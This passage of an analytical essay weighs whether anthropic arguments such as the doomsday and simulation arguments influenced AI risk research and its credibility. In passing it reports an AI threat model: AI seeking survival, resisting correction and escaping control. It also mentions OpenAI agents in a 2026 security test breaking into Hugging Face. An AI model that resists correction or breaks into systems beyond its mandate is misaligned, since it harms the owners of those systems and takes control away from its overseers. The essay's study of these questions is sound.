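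Yudkowsky had many contacts with the philosophers at Oxford. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that FHI helped start in 2006. In the arguments about AI, the clearest influence was Yudkowsky's on Bostrom, who referred readers to his work in 2002 when warning about badly chosen goals.

### Which interest came first

Khatchadourian's profile includes two AI researchers who came to AI risk through their own field. Eric Horvitz, who organised a 2009 meeting on the long-term effects of AI, had been friendly with I. J. Good, the statistician who predicted an intelligence explosion. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, drew a warning from nuclear physics, where Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933 and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

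The table sorts these two and eight other early figures by which interest came first.

| Order of interests | People |
|---|---|
| Anthropic questions first | Leslie, Rees, Tegmark, Aguirre |
| Both at about the same time | Bostrom |
| AI first | Yudkowsky, Tallinn |
| AI, without notable anthropic work | Price, Horvitz, Russell |

Five of the ten had worked on anthropic questions before or around the time they took up AI. None of them says in these accounts that an anthropic argument convinced them AI was dangerous.

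The proportion is also weak evidence that anthropic reasoning caused concern about AI, because the table includes only people who became concerned. Carter, Gott and Weinberg did at least as much work on anthropic reasoning as anyone in the table, but none of them became known for warning about AI. Testing whether the reasoning has this effect would require comparing everyone who studied it with similar people who did not.

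A common background could explain much of the overlap. Tallinn, who trained as a physicist, told Hsu that AI safety circles had surprisingly many physicists. Hsu thought this was because physicists are willing to examine questions from first principles. Tallinn added that he was drawn to ideas that sound crazy but would be extremely important if true. Someone with those tastes might well become interested in both the doomsday argument and superintelligence, without one interest leading to the other.

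The institutes also shared people and money. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants in 2015.

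## Whether the arguments helped or hurt the field's credibility

Nobody can observe how AI risk research would have fared without anthropic arguments. Their effect on the field's reputation is also hard to separate from other influences, because many of the people who discussed the doomsday argument also hoped for a transhumanist future and warned about AI. The evidence is indirect and consists of people's accounts of what persuaded them or put them off, writing by reviewers and critics, the premises of later warnings about AI, and histories of the field.

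Selection also biases testimony. People who find an argument convincing tend to join the field and later explain how they got there. A computer scientist who dismissed the field after hearing the claim that we probably live in a simulation is unlikely to have written about it. Published critics fill some of this gap, but their objections may not be about anthropic reasoning. Someone can dislike transhumanism, or distrust calculations in which trillions of future lives outweigh everything else, without having an opinion about SSA or SIA.

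### Journals, physicists and publicity

Anthropic arguments reached respected journals long before most arguments about AI did. *Nature* published Gott's paper in 1993 and one by Tegmark and Bostrom in 2005. *Mind* published Korb and Oliver's objections in 1998, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published Bostrom's paper on Adam and Eve in 2001. As late as 2015, Khatchadourian wrote that people had argued about AI online and in newspapers and magazines, "beyond the ambit of peer-reviewed journals".

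The anthropic papers showed that people could write about human extinction with definitions, calculations and replies to objections, and that good journals would publish the results. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a short 2008 article, Bostrom wrote that philosophers had examined the argument closely and found "no simple or trivial flaw". An argument can still fail for a complicated reason, but crank arguments are rarely so hard for specialists to refute.

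This rigour did not carry over to claims about AI, because a careful paper about birth ranks cannot show what goals a machine will have. Academic work on AI risk had to develop separately. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that scholars had by then analysed the danger at length, but hardly anyone had published a rigorous case against it.

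Physicists may also have helped the field's credibility. Introducing Bostrom in the Mindscape episode *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, Sean Carroll compared the doomsday argument to reasoning that many cosmologists use to judge whether a model of the universe is natural. Khatchadourian thought figures such as Martin Rees made Bostrom's ideas about AI more respectable because they had credentials the former Extropians lacked. But Rees's credentials came from astrophysics, and he found the doomsday argument unconvincing.

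Two meetings of AI researchers suggest that other factors affected the field's credibility more than anthropic arguments did. At Eric Horvitz's 2009 meeting at Asilomar, most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and worried about raising unfounded alarm. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term effects, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain of safety for fifty years. Bart Selman, a co-organiser, described the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial".

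The doomsday argument had been in print for twenty years by the time of the Asilomar meeting, and it had not become any stronger by the 2015 meeting, but AI had improved. Neural networks had begun to recognise speech and images far better than before, and Stuart Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly everyone he spoke to had seen progress they did not expect. The researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research to describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions. *Superintelligence* had also appeared between the two meetings, so the researchers had a detailed argument to consider as well as better machines.

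Anthropic arguments brought publicity. Poundstone (2019) wrote a popular book about the doomsday argument, and the simulation argument became far better known. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, used it to introduce Bostrom's latest views on AI. Al-Sibai also called some of Bostrom's ideas "bizarre", including the hope that our superintelligence would get along with those of aliens, and contrasted them with his more down-to-earth views on present AI. Readers who see the warning about AI alongside such ideas may take it less seriously. Some commentators rejected the simulation argument outright, and the podcast Our Opinions Are Correct devoted a 2025 episode to rejecting it.

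Defenders can also credit anthropic reasoning with teaching people to think about disasters that have never happened. Khatchadourian reports Bostrom's point that we cannot calculate the probability of extinction from history, because nobody can go through it twice. That is a useful answer to people who dismiss a danger because it has no precedent. But people had learned to think this way without anthropic arguments. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and a later study concluded from physics that the fear was unreasonable. Nobody needed a theory of observers to see that past survival was no evidence that a bomb not yet built would be safe. For natural hazards, where the anthropic shadow would make a difference, Thomas's criticism suggests that the lesson was partly wrong.

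### Charges of religion and crankery

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and commentator on technology, told Khatchadourian that even calling the disagreement over AI a debate was a mistake. He thought it was "really about religion" and that people were using an end-of-days story to cope with the human condition.

Lanier did not mention the doomsday argument in the remarks Khatchadourian quotes, and it fits his description badly, though its name makes it an easy target for that charge. Many Extropians hoped for immortality and a populated galaxy, and they found the argument unwelcome. People who wanted comfort from metaphysics were unlikely to choose it. The simulation argument fits better, since it allows for a creator outside our world who could end it.

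Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", but his disagreement with Bostrom was about timing. He accepted that AI researchers would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and had written a brief paper on them decades earlier, but he thought the problem too distant to work on productively. He said that nobody responsible would expect "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. That forecast was wrong, since AI systems were proving new theorems eleven years later, though the error does not show how dangerous such systems are.

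Bostrom gave the best evidence of an image problem. He told Khatchadourian that writing about the future in general had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics avoided it because they feared being taken for "flaky, crackpot" types. His examples were the popular media, science fiction, and retired physicists who write popular books. On this account, the bad reputation existed before he wrote about AI, and his use of formal probability may have been a way to escape it.

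The clearest criticism of anthropic reasoning itself came from academics. Greenberg attacked the doomsday argument in his review of Leslie's book, and Beard, Rowe and Fox, who study extinction risk, rated such arguments very low for rigour. These criticisms probably hurt the credibility of Leslie's 30 per cent estimate somewhat, and deservedly, since most of it came from the doomsday argument. But they need not have discredited the rest of the subject. Tännsjö, for example, rejected the doomsday argument but remained sympathetic to Leslie's main point.

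### Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that their paper aims to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can do, became a dominant goal in AI.

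Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building it, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because safety protocols can be developed for those.

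Gebru and Torres's criticism covers the circles in which anthropic arguments spread, including the Extropians. A racist email Bostrom sent in the 1990s, which became public in 2023, gave readers a concrete reason to take the criticism seriously. But Gebru and Torres object here to values and the concentration of power, not to any method of reasoning about observers. Torres knew the anthropic arguments well, having discussed them with Beard in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

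The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true, but this answers only part of the criticism. A company could use a sound argument about extinction to distract regulators from the harm its products already cause, so the complaint about accountability would stand even if the danger were real.

Swoboda and colleagues examined that complaint, which Gebru and others have also made in the press. As they reconstruct it, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation, and turns the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the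 worry. They also noted that many people who warn of extinction are academics or campaigners with no stake in an AI company. Their reply shows that the critics have not proved their causal claim, though it does not rule out that companies sometimes use the subject in this way.

### Becker's book and its critics

The journalist Adam Becker attacked Silicon Valley's vision of the future in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He has a doctorate in cosmology, the field in which anthropic reasoning began, but he made a different case when he discussed the book with Duran in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*. He said that belief in the singularity wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity that engineers can increase, and assumes that technology will keep growing exponentially. He also said that the belief "looks like it's a religion and it's wrong", but unlike Lanier, he did not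 rest his case on the resemblance, and said that a belief can look like a religion and still be true.

A summary of his chapter on effective altruism, *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, lists further objections. Becker thinks that Ord and MacAskill underrate climate change, and that longtermist calculations are unreliable because a tiny change in a probability can reverse their conclusions. Khatchadourian's profile contains a good example. Bostrom supposed that there is a 1 per cent chance of a future full of digital minds. He reasoned that lowering existential risk by only 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth as much as 10²⁰ present lives. The number of future lives this requires is:

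lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁰, so lives = 10⁴²

Khatchadourian says this future contains trillions of minds, about 30 orders of magnitude too few. If it contained one trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth a ten-billionth of a life.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the doomsday argument can cancel the extra value of a very populous future, so someone who distrusts calculations based on such large stakes might welcome it. Becker's complaint about very large stakes is therefore separate from anthropic reasoning, and the two can even support each other.

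Becker also uses an argument from the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that the risk of extinction will fall almost to zero once humanity gets through its present dangers. Thorstad says that to last a billion years, humanity would need an annual risk of no more than one in a billion. Even then, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 37 per cent. A commenter on the summary replied that independent settlements on several planets could make the risk extremely low. For instance, if each of ten settlements had a separate 1 per cent chance of perishing in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be 1 in 10²⁰. The commenter conceded that this would not protect against a disaster that strikes every settlement, such as vacuum decay or a hostile AI.

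The political scientist Henry Farrell came closer to criticising anthropic reasoning in his review of the book. Farrell (2025) complained in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that debates about AI measure real systems against imaginary ones from science fiction and "thought experiments from analytic philosophy". He also described Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment from the rationalist movement in which a future AI torments everyone who knew it might exist and did not do all they could to create it. The simulation argument is open to a similar complaint, since it relies on guesses about what advanced civilisations would do. Farrell did not think such visions were stupid, and allowed that the breakthroughs in AI might not have happened without them.

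The futurist David Wood (2025) defended the concern about AI in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, arguing that Becker attacks weak versions of it. In Wood's view, developers do not have to understand or copy the human brain, because they train AI systems instead of specifying every part. The danger also does not require a single scale of intelligence. No one number measures all the ways in which humans outperform chimpanzees, yet humans control chimpanzees' future. For Wood, the important question is whether AI escapes human understanding and control.

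Wood also accused Becker of dismissing Bostrom's views on AI because of what Bostrom had said about race. If Becker did so, he was wrong to dismiss the arguments, which anyone can assess without trusting Bostrom. Dismissing Bostrom's estimates for that reason would be less of a mistake, because when he put the probability of existential disaster at 25 per cent or more in 2002, he gave no calculation and readers had to rely on his judgement.

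### What later warnings assume

A simple way to test whether the case for AI risk depends on anthropic reasoning is to remove every premise about our position as observers and see what is left. Swoboda and colleagues set out the standard argument in roughly these steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do. King Midas had the same trouble when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
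2. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably seek things that help it succeed, such as resources and its own survival.
3. It may be able to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. If it is superintelligent by then, people will almost certainly fail to regain control.

All five are claims about machines and the people who build them, so followers of SSA and SIA could agree on every one. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a danger from misuse, which doesn't depend on SSA or SIA either. In one experiment, researchers easily turned an AI system for designing medicines into one that generated thousands of possible chemical weapons.

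Swoboda and colleagues examined the three objections they considered most popular: the distraction argument, an argument about human frailty, and one about the checkpoints at which people could intervene. Neither the doomsday argument nor the simulation argument is on the list, which might suggest that neither badly damaged the case for AI risk, though Swoboda and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. Some critics dispute the standard argument directly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

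Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses anthropic reasoning to discuss how hard human-level AI is to build and how a machine might behave if it suspected it was in a simulation. His reasons for thinking advanced AI dangerous correspond to steps 1 and 2 and do not depend on the anthropic passages.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. His 2019 work on natural extinction had raised the question of selection effects, but the answer could not change an estimate of the risk from AI, only of natural risks.

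The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories disagreed about anthropic reasoning. Bostrom had often defended the doomsday argument, Yudkowsky had objected to it, and MacAskill had used a similar argument to doubt that our time is especially important. A shared anthropic premise therefore could not have been their reason for signing.

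Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most alarming case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Arc describes the book's core argument as simple, starting from the prospect of artificial minds that are better and faster than ours. Yudkowsky had already explained his pessimism in a 2022 post, which Kraus quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He thought it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He based this view on engineering and human effort, not on anthropic reasoning about birth ranks.

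Arc's reviewer also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares played down their transhumanism to build a broad coalition. If so, they saw it as a liability with the public. Playing it down did not win over every critic. Becker's review of the book in *The Atlantic* was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", according to Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Within the field, the dispute was largely about policy. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that mainstream safety organisations considered the pair's proposals impossible to carry out. One would ban owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

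The early anthropic writers left the field the concept of existential risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, cite Bostrom's 2002 paper when they define the term. They sort the dangers of AI by cause into misuse by people, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the effects of AI on society as a whole. They stress that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. That is a reason for prevention under any view of how observers should reason.

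### Gowers and the evidence from AI systems

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how he changed his mind. He used to worry about climate change instead. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main objection then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks his objections were the kind that make people who know the subject roll their eyes.

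Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he did not want, just as he had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian. Strange philosophical arguments had not kept him away. He began studying the subject after another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He agreed because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried to be. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

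Gowers mentions the calculation that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, counting only people alive now. Because it leaves out future generations, the figure would not shrink if the doomsday argument made a long future less probable, and Becker's objection to sums about the far future does not apply.

The abilities and behaviour of AI systems also played a part. Immediately after winning a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research. He feared extinction, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gowers writes that he did not know about some of the more disturbing aspects of the incident when he began his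 essay.

By 2026 writers on AI risk could point to the behaviour of real AI systems, as Grey and Segerie had done in 2025. In 1998 Bostrom and Hanson had no such systems to examine, and argued using thought experiments about urns, stones and amnesia. The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that AI systems may act in ways their makers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that people would be unable to regain control, because the agents involved were not superintelligent.

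Sceptics have changed their questions too. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed:

R = H × E × V

He complains that people who warn about AI rarely say what the hazard is. If AI helps someone make a deadly virus, the hazard is the virus, and AI may only bring forward an invention that would have come anyway. He would therefore spend more on public health. His advice is sensible, but if defences take years to build, it matters how soon the virus could be made. He treats an AI that tries to dominate humanity separately, and suggests studying how much it would cost to run, who would pay for it, and whether people could cut off its supply of energy and parts.
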